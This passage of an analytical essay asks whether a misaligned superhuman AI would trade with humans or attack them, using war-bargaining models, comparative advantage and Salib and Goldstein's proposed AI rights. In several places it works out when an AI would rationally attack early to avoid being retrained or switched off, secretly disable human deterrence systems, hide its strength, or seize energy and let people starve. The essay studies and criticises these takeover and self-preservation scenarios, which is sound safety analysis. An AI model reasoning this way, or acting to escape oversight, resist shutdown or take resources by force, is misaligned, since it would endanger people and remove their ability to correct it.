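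An AI can't prove much by telling people how strong it is, because a weak AI would have reason to make the same claim. Proving its strength can also have drawbacks. Fearon points out that a state which explains how it would win may lose the ability to do so, and an AI that revealed a flaw in the power grid would help engineers repair it. Barnett's critic thinks that an AI could demonstrate its abilities, but that the demonstration might do serious harm or give up the advantage of surprise.

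Commitment problems can cause a war even when both sides know everything. In a simple example, resources yield one unit in each of eleven periods, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of the yield. The AI's chance of winning is 0.5 in the first period and 0.99 in the ten that follow. If humans fight at once, they can expect half of 0.8 units in each of eleven periods, or 4.4 units in all. If they wait, they can get at most the whole unit in the first period. After that the AI need offer only 0.008 units a period, which is what humans could then expect from fighting, so waiting is worth at most 1.08 units and humans do better by fighting at once.

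The AI would rather avoid this war. Each side expects 4.4 units from fighting now, and the full eleven units could be divided to give both more than that. The AI would promise such a division, but from the second period on it could get 0.792 units a period by force, so it would have no reason to accept less. Even if humans made all the offers, the AI would concede at most 0.208 a period. Humans would then get 3.08 from waiting, less than the 4.4 they expect from fighting. A much smaller shift can have the same effect. If the AI sets the terms and its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to only 0.6, waiting is worth 4.2 to humans.

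Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a war fears the terms it will have to accept later, and needn't fear an attack. When the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991, it was in no danger of invasion, but in Fearon's reading it was worried about what Iraq could demand once Iraq controlled much more of the world's oil. Goldstein expects AI's power to shift further and faster than a state's usually does. More data and computing power have improved AI systems fairly predictably, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may come to speed up the development of their successors.

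Powell shows that when both sides care enough about the future, war follows if one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), whichever side makes the offers. That threshold is 25 percentage points when d is 0.2 and a tenth of a point when d is 0.001. Rearranging the bargaining formulas gives the same threshold for two other kinds of failure: disagreements about the odds, as in the example above, and first-strike advantages, where a side is more likely to win if it attacks than if it waits to be attacked. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Like the thief who kills the shopkeeper, they aren't restrained by the prospect of future dealings.

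If the stronger side would lose little by fighting, the weaker side gets worse terms and any peace is easier to upset. Peace should be most fragile while AI is still gaining on humans. An AI that would already win 999 times in 1,000 can barely improve its odds and has little need to strike first. If it would still lose something by fighting, humans might then have a fairly stable peace on very poor terms.

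The AI may be the side with reason to attack early. Salib and Goldstein note that companies currently own the AI systems they make, and that a company will want to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. An AI that expects its owner to switch it off or retrain it next month loses little by attacking now, even if its chances are poor.

Humans might fail to act on this calculation. The model treats them as a single player, but another reader of Goldstein's post thought neither humans nor AIs were likely to be so united. In Powell's model of a state with two factions, the faction in power may choose a war that leaves the country worse off, because winning helps the faction keep power. Similar conflicts of interest could keep people from stopping an AI early. A company or government that was making money from the AI, or feared falling behind a rival, might refuse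 to stop it even if humanity as a whole would gain from a shutdown.

Bargains can also change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are agreements about whether an AI may improve its own abilities and whether it must have an off-switch, both of which affect who would win a later fight. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which every piece of territory that one state gives up makes the other slightly stronger. If the gains in strength are smooth, the two never fight. The stronger state keeps asking for a little more, and each time giving way is no worse for the weaker one than war. But a large enough jump in strength leads to war. Humans who handed over factories, power stations and weapons to AIs in small steps might likewise give up nearly everything without resistance ever seeming worthwhile.

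Goldstein's proposed remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, more research into how AI systems reason, and limits on how quickly they improve. Better measurement would help prevent honest mistakes about strength, but it could make a commitment problem worse. Powell recalls that Britain became more willing to fight during 1939 because it grew surer of Hitler's aims, and people who learned that an AI was about to become unbeatable might react the same way. Limits on the speed of improvement would address the shift in power itself. A moderately strong AI might welcome them because, as Fearon points out, a rising power can have reason to restrict its own strength if this saves it from attack. Humans would need a way to check that the AI kept to the limits.

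A war between humans and AIs might be hard to contain. Wars between humans sometimes stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping points, such as a river or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show it too. AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a group of computers. Both ideas rely on humans being able to retaliate, so they would do little to restrain an AI that humans could not hurt.

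### Threatening to destroy what the AI wants

Humans might be able to keep d high on purpose, and Salib and Goldstein point out that they could do this even if they couldn't win. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier, and so would a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Retreating armies have burned crops for a similar reason, though this starved their own people. Salib and Goldstein think humans could do without the most advanced chips more easily than an AI could, so carrying out the threat would hurt humans less than the AI.

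Even a fairly unreliable threat could make a large difference. An AI that was certain to win, and would lose only 0.1% of what it wanted by fighting, would concede no more than 0.1% to avoid a fight. If there were also a 10% chance that its attack would destroy everything it wanted, it would expect to get only about 90% by fighting and would concede up to about 10%.

But this changes only the most the AI would concede. The least humans would accept stays the same or falls, since a more destructive war is worse for them too. An AI that bargained well could still offer them close to that minimum. Humans could try to do better by making the destruction automatic unless they received a decent share, but then nobody could stop it if a false alarm set it off.

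Whoever controlled the system could also use it to blackmail other people. The AI would have strong reasons to find and secretly disable the system, or to attack before humans finished building it. It would also try to predict whether people would carry out the threat, and it might predict this better than they could.

Barnett's critic doubts that humans could threaten enough damage. Once AIs had spread so widely that people couldn't switch them off, even all the world's nuclear weapons might not destroy enough of what the AIs wanted. The critic thinks a device that goes off if humans lose control of it might be useful, because it would let humans punish an AI that broke an agreement after growing stronger. That would ease the commitment problem until the AI could disarm the device.

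Guarding against a threat also takes resources. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI that had to protect its chip factories from people indefinitely might reason similarly. In the bargaining model, the AI would do better to attack once guarding against humans took a larger share of its resources each period than a war would destroy, even if humans asked for no more than their minimum. A threat of destruction makes that war more damaging to the AI, but it also gives the AI more to guard against.

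## Whether humans would still have anything worth buying

The third premise of the hopeful argument is that people's willing work is valuable. The main reason to think it would stay valuable to an AI that did every job better is the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo published in 1817 to explain trade between countries. The theory is sound, but people often overstate what it proves about AI.

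### What Ricardo proved

Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade whenever their relative costs differ, even if one can make everything with fewer resources. A good's relative cost is how much of another good its producer gives up to make it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short online essay, works through a case in which a human and an AI can each make hamburgers and cat videos, and energy is the only input.

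| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

With the energy each needs to make a video, a human could make one hamburger and an AI could make four. Both therefore gain if the human trades a video for more than one hamburger but fewer than four. If they trade one video for two hamburgers, the human spends 10,000 joules making the video instead of 20,000 making the hamburgers, and the AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers instead of 20 making the video.

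So the trade saves the AI 10 joules. If it instead took the 10,000 joules the human uses to make one video, it could make 500 videos. Even if the human gave the video away, the AI would save only 20 joules, because that is all it needs to make one itself. The gap widens as the AI improves. If it became ten times as efficient at both tasks, the same trade would save it 1 joule, while taking the 10,000 joules would let it make 5,000 videos.

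If the AI would lose only the trade by trying and failing to take the energy, then on these figures the attempt would be worth making with about a one in a thousand chance of success. The essay puts the chance at one in fifty thousand, which its own figures don't support, but either number is tiny.

This is consistent with Ricardo's theorem, which assumes that a party that doesn't trade is left alone with what it has. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines an evil Ricardo whose model has England conquer Portugal and tell everyone there what to produce. England would still do best to assign each country the work it was relatively good at. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but not whether the workers get paid or could have refused. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage would lead an AI to trade with people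 who were already protected in some other way, but would not itself protect them.

### Scarce chips and scarce energy

The case for the lasting value of human work starts from the premise that humans and AI need different resources, unlike in the hamburger example, where both want the same one. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at every one of them. AI needs computing power, which is limited at any time, and human brains and muscles don't use any.

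In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing lets an AI work as a doctor for an hour and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor would produce $200. The same computing would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. If the AI works as the engineer and the human as the doctor, they produce $2,200 together. If they swapped jobs, the human would have to produce more than $1,200 as an engineer for the total to be higher.

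He compares the AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires one anyway, because he has better things to do with his time. But the venture capitalist is short of time because there is only one of him. Salib and Goldstein, who use a similar example about a lawyer and her accountant, accept that AIs will probably not be short of time, because they can copy themselves and work in parallel. If copying took no resources, an AI with typing to do would make another copy to do it. Each copy needs chips and electricity, though, so Salib and Goldstein look there for a limit on how much work AIs can do.

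Salib and Goldstein return to their AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers, and suppose that it is also better than people at maintaining its own servers. If it is short of chips, every hour of computing it spends steering a repair robot is an hour it can't spend finding primes. It would do better to hire people to look after the servers and give them in return something that takes it little computing to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine. If it is short of energy, it would do better to make the repairs itself, because it can do them with less energy than people need to live. They say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

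They derive two conditions for lasting trade from this. The AI's scarcest resource must be one that human work hardly uses, and each extra unit of that resource must stay very valuable to the AI. Their prime-hunting AI meets the second condition because there are infinitely many primes, so it can always use more computing. They argue that an AI that meets both conditions could gain from trade with humans however intelligent it became.

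Whether human work is worth buying depends heavily on which resource is scarcest. Suppose a robot uses one unit of computing and one of energy to do a day's repairs, while a human doing the same repairs uses no computing and ten units of energy.

| Value of one unit of computing, in units of energy | Cost of the robot | Cost of the human | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 10 | Human |
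| 20 | 21 | 10 | Human |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Robot |

The human keeps the job only while a unit of computing is worth more than nine units of energy. An AI short of chips would have good reason to build more. Doing so would make chips less scarce and increase the energy needed to run them, which would move the AI towards the bottom row.

Smith accepts that if more energy simply meant more computing, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. But he argues that chips are hard to make for reasons that have little to do with energy. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and notes that energy prices have changed little over time. However, Rock's law describes chipmaking by human engineers. An AI that far exceeded them would presumably work hard on whatever limited its own supply of chips, so human workers' advantage seems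 more likely to be temporary than permanent.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, adds that workers use up valuable things besides their own time. Few patients would choose a human surgeon over an AI surgeon with a higher success rate, even if the human cost less. Suppose a human technician saves the prime-hunter an hour of computing per shift, but each shift carries a one-in-a-thousand greater chance than with a robot of ruining a server that had 10,000 hours of use left. On average the AI would lose ten hours for each one it saved, so it shouldn't let the technician in even for free. The reply also points out that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person.

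One reader defended Smith by arguing that human work would be worse but much cheaper, since the AIs would all be busy with research worth far more. This answers the objection when bad work spoils only the product, but not when a worker's mistakes destroy something the AI is short of.

If energy did become the limit, Smith expects that governments would restrict how much of it AI could take, or would tax AI's owners. When he republished the essay in 2026, he described it as an argument for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. Such laws may be sensible if humans own the AIs, as he assumes. He lists AIs coming to own themselves as a separate worry. A misaligned AI strong enough to overpower governments wouldn't have to obey their limits on its energy use.

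### Wages when machines can do all the work

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power (compute). In the model, the amount of any kind of work done is L + Q/α, where L is the human labour used, Q is the compute used, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work increases or its value rises without limit. Energy and food production are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including live performance, is supplementary. As compute grows, AIs take on all the bottleneck work. If they left some of it entirely to humans, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until it became profitable to move AIs into it. So Smith's arrangement,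 in which AIs stay out of medicine because engineering pays better, can't last if both are bottlenecks.

In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output ends up as A × (Q + H). Q is the amount of compute, A is what one unit of compute produces, and H is all human labour, measured by the compute needed to replace it. A worker whose job would take α units of compute earns A × α. Wages stay above zero because compute is scarce, but nobody can earn more than it would cost to have a machine do their job. That cap also applies to people who keep supplementary jobs.

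Smith claims that comparative advantage would still matter however abundant computing became, because a richer society would keep bidding up the price of AI's best uses without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of an extra unit of compute levels off at A, so wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing. He also considers AI that does scientific research, which would improve technology and make each unit of compute more productive. By the same formula, wages would then rise too, but labour's share of income would still fall towards zero.

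He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. With eight billion people, labour's share would then be less than one part in 10²⁶.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn their old wages, so their work must be worth at least that much outside the zone if the economy is using everyone efficiently. He points out that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The argument also assumes, as Ricardo's theorem does, that people can choose to be left alone.

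Good wages wouldn't necessarily give an AI much reason to protect the people who earned them. Restrepo notes that when one of Ricardo's two countries is large enough, it makes both goods itself and sets their relative price. In the hamburger example, a large AI economy would make both videos and hamburgers, and the price of a human's video would settle at four hamburgers. This is the most the human could get, and it leaves the AIs no savings from trading. The wage formula works the same way, since an employer pays a worker exactly what the saved compute would have produced. Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he models they would not be missed.

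Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question parts of this picture and consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Materials such as rare earth minerals might limit growth however capable AI became. Wages have also tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. If the owners of AI firms gained overwhelming political power, workers might not receive what their work added to output.

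Others think human work could stay important for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) observes that seeing, walking and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics. If physical work takes enough computing, humans could keep doing some of the bottleneck work for a long time. This could last indefinitely only if machines were never able to do the work or the supply of computing stopped growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that the real limit on growth is the cost of having humans verify what AIs produce. Its model predicts that without enough checking, AIs would produce work that only looks useful and drains the economy's capital.

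Whether human work gives a misaligned AI a reason to keep the peace depends on who is paying for that work. People want someone to check that AI serves their interests, but an AI with other interests has no use for such a check. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom a machine could hardly replace because spectators care about human struggle. This demand may also keep people employed by one another, but it gives an AI no reason to spare them unless the AI shares the spectators' interest. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain tasks, though they call this speculative.

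They also suggest that human work could grow as a share of the economy as AI made other goods cheap. Farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the American economy in this way as they became more productive. But that requires important work that only people can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, leave open whether such work will always exist. They rank human tasks by how much computing each would take. If there is no upper limit to the computing a task can require, some tasks always remain for humans. If there is a limit, perhaps because the brain has finite computing power, machines eventually do everything. According to Smith's summary of their results, wages then collapse abruptly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

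Restrepo also finds that pay could fall suddenly. If computing is plentiful and AI lacks only the know-how, a group of workers can earn high wages for the last task that AI can't do. Once AI learns the task, their pay falls to the value of the compute they save. Any loss an AI would suffer by harming those workers would shrink just as suddenly.

A wage can also be positive and still too low to live on, as Barnett warned in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). A human body runs on about 100 watts. If energy was the scarce resource and an AI could do someone's job with 10 watts, the AI would never pay that person more than 10 watts' worth. The person would starve despite still having a comparative advantage at something. Markets have taken resources away from poor people before. Smith mentions the view that growing crops for sale worsened a late nineteenth-century famine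 in India that killed millions.

### Horses, a billionaire and ants

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines made redundant. Their comparative advantage was in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them, and Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890. Smith attributes this to the city land that stables took up and the time people spent looking after horses, both of which had become more valuable for other purposes. In Smith's account, food was not the problem, because it was getting cheaper.

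*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that horses are not a counterexample to comparative advantage, because they never traded with their owners and couldn't opt out. That defends the theory, but it doesn't reassure people, who might not be able to opt out either. A better reason to doubt the comparison between people and horses is that people own property and can organise, vote and go to court. How much these advantages would help depends on whether the AI has to respect them.

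In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues against the idea that AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it.

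Yudkowsky compares trying to earn the sunlight to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault might want a cookie, and might even get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from it, but he can buy one for less elsewhere. The price of the alternative also caps wages in Restrepo's model.

If the AIs are short of energy, the cap is the energy that human labour would save them. At 100 watts each, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts. If an AI needed the same power to do the same work, all human labour together would save it 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 200,000 of the roughly 170 million gigawatts of sunlight reaching Earth. An AI more efficient than the human body would save less energy, so it would offer even less for the work.

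Yudkowsky stresses that his comparison shows only that great wealth doesn't create the wish to give. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a stranger if he wanted to, and an AI that cared about people even slightly might give up a little sunlight as a gift.

People who expect no trade with superhuman AI often point out that humans don't trade with ants. One reply is that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or driving pests off crops. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. By a rough estimate, they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clear of crumbs for $5 a day, while light cleaning by people in the United States costs about $35 an hour. People can kill ants but couldn't force them to do this work.

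On this view, humans don't trade with ants because they can't tell them what the job is or what it pays, and ants may lack the memory to keep a bargain for five minutes. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin connect Restrepo's model with a similar idea, that an AI might keep trading with much weaker creatures because its own time and effort would always have other uses.

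Critics answer that people communicate quite well with some animals and still don't trade with them on equal terms. People own dogs and horses and breed them to suit human needs. Beekeepers take their bees' honey and may replace it with cheap syrup. A dog owner would probably gladly bargain with the dog over what it eats on walks, but would still expect to own it.

Another objection is that ants fail to communicate because they can't think flexibly. An ant working as a cleaner would have to notice what needs doing and remember why, and language wouldn't give it that ability. Humans might similarly be unable to follow most of what a superhuman AI wanted. The reply is that some useful bargains are very simple. If ants could understand an offer of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the kitchen, they would save people trouble.

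Ants would be worth hiring because people can't build machines that do what ants do, but AIs probably will eventually be able to build machines that do everything people do. This is the most serious difference between the two cases, and it is conceded in the defence of trade itself. An AI would also have reason to choose a machine that won't sabotage the job over a worker who might. The example of the ants shows that a weak creature can still be useful, but people would be useful only until an AI could replace them.

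### Selling work and selling property

People could still sell land, minerals, power stations and chip factories even when nobody needed their work. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI might buy resources it could use better than their owners could, and that fighting over them would destroy some of them. They add that this reason for peace would last only until the AI had acquired the resources. After that, the legal rights they propose would protect people only if human work were worth something to the AI.

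Even the first sale depends on the price. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to its human owners and 300 to an AI. A sale at any price between those figures would leave both better off. Now suppose the AI would certainly win a fight for the land, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the land's value. Seizing the land would be worth 240 to the AI, so it would prefer to buy only at a price below 60. The owners would refuse that price if they were free to keep the land.

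People who own land or shares in AI companies could earn income from them without working. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect such income to make most people much better off, even though they accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence. Many people own little or nothing, so everyone would benefit only if governments shared out some of the gains. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing what it earns.

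These proposals could work well as long as the owners of AI obey the law. But Garett Jones's critics point out that property is easier to steal than labour. An AI that killed its landlord would keep the land without paying rent.

Restrepo argues that even if wages fell in an economy that needs scarce land and energy as well as computing, the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would rise. People couldn't be worse off as a group, he reasons, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor." This argument depends on people's ownership of land and other resources, which lasts only while someone enforces it. If a far stronger AI didn't respect that ownership, the rising value of land and energy would give the AI more to gain by taking them.

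## Whether continued trade or taxation would be worth more than seizure

The fourth premise of the hopeful argument is that a stronger party gains more from years of dealing with people than from taking everything they own at once. Whether this is true of an AI depends on how much it would gain each year and how much it cares about gains far in the future. There are two formal models of this choice. In the first, people and AIs trade under laws that give AIs some of the rights companies have. In the second, the AI becomes too strong for any law to restrain and chooses between robbing people and taxing them.

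### A fight that neither side wants

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which a company may delete or retrain its AI at will, and the police would take the company's side if the AI resisted. Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can either attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. For the AI, it means anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. A side that attacked would try to defeat the other permanently, because a limited attack invites retaliation. If an AI killed one chief executive to avoid deletion, for example, everyone else would soon act against it. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

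| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order follows from assuming that fighting destroys things, that attacking is better than being caught defending, and that two attacks destroy more than one.

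Companies have a further reason to attack. A company that replaces a misaligned AI with a better one keeps the whole benefit, while other people bear much of the risk that the AI will fight back. Threatening to punish the AI with a fine won't deter it from fighting back if it already expects to be deleted.

Different starting payoffs can remove the prisoner's dilemma without any change in the law. In one extension of the model, AIs rely heavily on human workers and people rely heavily on AI. Peace is then worth 4,000 to each side. Attacking a peaceful partner is worth only 3,000 to the AI and 2,000 to humans, so neither gains by striking first unless it expects the other to strike. If they rely on each other less, peace is worth 3,500 to each, but the AI can get 4,000 by attacking. The AI therefore attacks, and humans, foreseeing this, attack too, although they would have preferred peace.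 Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to resolve.

### Why a right not to be shut down is fragile

An obvious remedy is to forbid companies from deleting an AI. Salib and Goldstein model this as a rule that makes humans treat AIs somewhat better but still lets humans take most of what AIs produce. The result is the exploited AI described earlier, which obeys because it gets 1,500 that way and would get only 1,000 by rebelling. Its owners go on exploiting it because they get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

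This peace depends on people exploiting the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful, so it would attack.

A small change in the payoffs also destroys the peace. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but an exploited AI and its owners have only 3,999 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Together they need more than 4,000, so no version of the right keeps the peace.

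Even where a suitable division exists, the AI has reason to doubt that it will last. Humans could otherwise take whatever the right gives the AI, so they would gain by weakening the right later. If humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to strike early, as Fearon's commitment problem describes. An AI that foresees either move faces the original dilemma again.

### Contracts, property and lawsuits

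Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which almost every country already gives to companies. The right to make contracts matters most because each contract can leave both sides better off, whereas a right not to be deleted mainly moves value from one side to the other.

Contracts also divide one large dispute into many small ones. An AI that wants computing power could buy it a unit at a time and pay with vaccines or other inventions. An ordinary court can handle a late delivery but not a takeover. At present, the AI couldn't rely on such a deal because its owner may forbid the trade or take the proceeds.

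Contracts need the other two rights because an AI that couldn't own property would lose whatever it earned, and an AI that anyone could lawfully damage would face threats presented as offers. Salib and Goldstein give an example from Portugal, where inquisitors targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their property. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to trade with Portuguese partners because they couldn't recover a loan from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

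Salib and Goldstein would give AIs much less than full citizenship. They make no firm prediction about whether AIs should vote, since foreign companies and immigrants often do business securely without a vote. They would refuse AIs a right to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in ability could upset the balance that keeps both sides peaceful. They would also refuse AIs broad privacy, because it would let an AI secretly develop new powers and hide its strength.

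With these rights in place, each round of honest trade is worth 3 to each side, as in the earlier sale between the buyer and the seller. Either side can still attack, which brings it 5,000 if the other is peaceful but ends all trade. After 1,667 rounds, trade has brought each side 5,001, more than a successful attack would. Salib and Goldstein therefore conclude that both sides can credibly commit to peace. By then, the total value in their model is more than 10,000 and still growing, compared with at most 6,000 without trade.

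They also cite evidence that trade has made people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Because chance decided who could trade, the result can't be due to peaceful people choosing to do more business. But the trial measured how people voted when their savings were at stake, so it isn't evidence of what an AI would do if it could take those savings.

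### Discounting and the number of rounds

The figure of 1,667 is based on valuing a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that they ignore discounting and that including it would in general just mean more rounds. This is true only for an extremely patient AI. If δ is the discount factor for one round, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), so no number of rounds is worth more than 5,000 unless δ is above 0.9994.

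| Discount factor per round (δ) | Value of trading forever | Rounds needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | No limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | No number is enough |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | No number is enough |

Whether 0.9994 is a demanding requirement depends on the length of a round. If the two sides complete one such trade a day, the AI must value a gain a year away at about 80% of the same gain now, as many human investors would. If they complete one a year, it must value a gain 1,150 years away at about half of the same gain now. Salib and Goldstein expect AI rights to make billions of contracts possible, so rounds might be very short. But the gain from each contract would then probably be a much smaller fraction of what a seizure would bring. The important comparison is between what trade earns in a year and the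 value of everything the AI could take.

The discount factor must also account for the chance that trade stops for reasons the AI can't control, such as legislators repealing its rights or a newer AI taking its customers. If that chance were one in a thousand each round, even an AI that didn't mind waiting would value all future trade at no more than 3,000, so it would attack.

Economic growth, by contrast, raises the value of continued trade. If each round's gain were 0.05% larger than the last, an AI with a discount factor of 0.999 would value trading forever at about 6,000 instead of 3,000. Whether trade is worth more than seizure therefore depends on rates of growth, risk and patience that nobody can yet estimate for a superhuman AI.

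The way the model counts earlier earnings is a separate problem. In the appendix, Salib and Goldstein work through a three-round game in which honest trade earns each side 4 a round, or 12 in total. A side that attacks a peaceful partner ends up with a total of 10, however late it strikes. After two peaceful rounds the AI has already earned 8, so it does better to trade in the third round, which adds 4, than to attack, which adds only 2.

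But it is hard to see why the AI would lose the 8 it had earned. If it could keep them, attacking in the third round would leave it with 18. Humans would have the same incentive to attack, so peace would break down from the last round backwards, as cooperation does between traders who know which month is their last.

Salib and Goldstein avoid this in their main model by leaving the number of rounds open, and they acknowledge that cooperation depends on doing so. Even then, an AI deciding whether to attack should consider only future trade. Each time it decides, it must expect at least 1,667 more rounds for peace to be the better choice, however many have already passed. A long record of peaceful trade would therefore not by itself show that an attack had stopped being worthwhile.

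### Peace that depends on trust

If the AI is patient enough and trade is worth more than 5,000, peace is stable because neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But mutual attack is also stable, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

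The better peace is than war, the less trust it requires. Let V be the value of lasting trade and q the chance that the other side is about to attack. Holding back is worth (1 − q)V, while attacking is worth 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q). If V is 5,001, the value after 1,667 rounds, a side should hold back only if it thinks q is below about one in a thousand. That threshold rises to one half if V is 6,000 and to five sixths if V is 10,000.

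Salib and Goldstein argue that rational players would choose peace because it leaves them far better off than war. One standard test is whether peace is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose peace or war. In their model, it is better only if trade is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 rounds without discounting, or a discount factor above 0.9995. If trade is worth between 5,000 and 6,000, both sides want peace but could still go to war because each suspects the other will attack.

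The law could reduce suspicion by showing the AI what humans intend. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. People would show good faith by agreeing to share what a weak AI produces even though they could keep everything. Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that the rights might be impossible to withdraw by arguing that people would quickly unite to override those rights if an AI attempted a takeover and failed. That may reassure people, but it gives an AI less reason to count on future trade, because it could lose its rights after a different AI frightened the public.

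Companies might also resist a law that gave AIs ownership of their earnings. A firm that spends billions of dollars training an AI expects to own what the AI earns. Under such a law, the firm would have less reason to build the AI, or more reason to build it somewhere without one.

### Rights that make an AI stronger

An AI that can own property can also use it to buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein describe a scenario in which people make peace with a moderately powerful AI that they might have defeated, and the AI grows rich and attacks once they have no chance of winning.

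They answer that a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack anyway, so in their model granting rights at worst delays the conflict. This argument depends on the original game being a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI might have stayed peaceful without rights, or if people would probably have won an early fight, the delay could leave people much worse off.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to get better at the jobs people still do best, and it could require them to report how they use their computing power. Rights make such duties enforceable, because an AI with money and contracts has something to lose. Courts would set the penalty based on how much the offence helped the AI escape control, since the offence might not yet have harmed anyone.

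This is more convincing than fining an AI that already expects to be deleted, but it works only while regulators can detect the offence and collect the penalty. Requiring AI to stay worse than people at some jobs would also deprive people of its help with those jobs.

Salib and Goldstein accept that neither the losses from fighting nor the gains from trade would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI, but these restraints can weaken gradually as AI becomes more powerful. If the AI could take all 6,000 units without destroying any, and trade with people brought it 0.3 a round instead of 3, it would need a discount factor above 0.99995 to stay peaceful. They counter that power can also remove reasons for conflict. For example, a more capable AI that was short of energy could build fusion reactors and then be short only of chips.

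### An AI that no government can punish

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) applies older theories of bandits and kings to the same problem. He imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc that people own to make them. He asks what would stop it from taking the zinc, first when a government can still punish it and then in progressively worse conditions.

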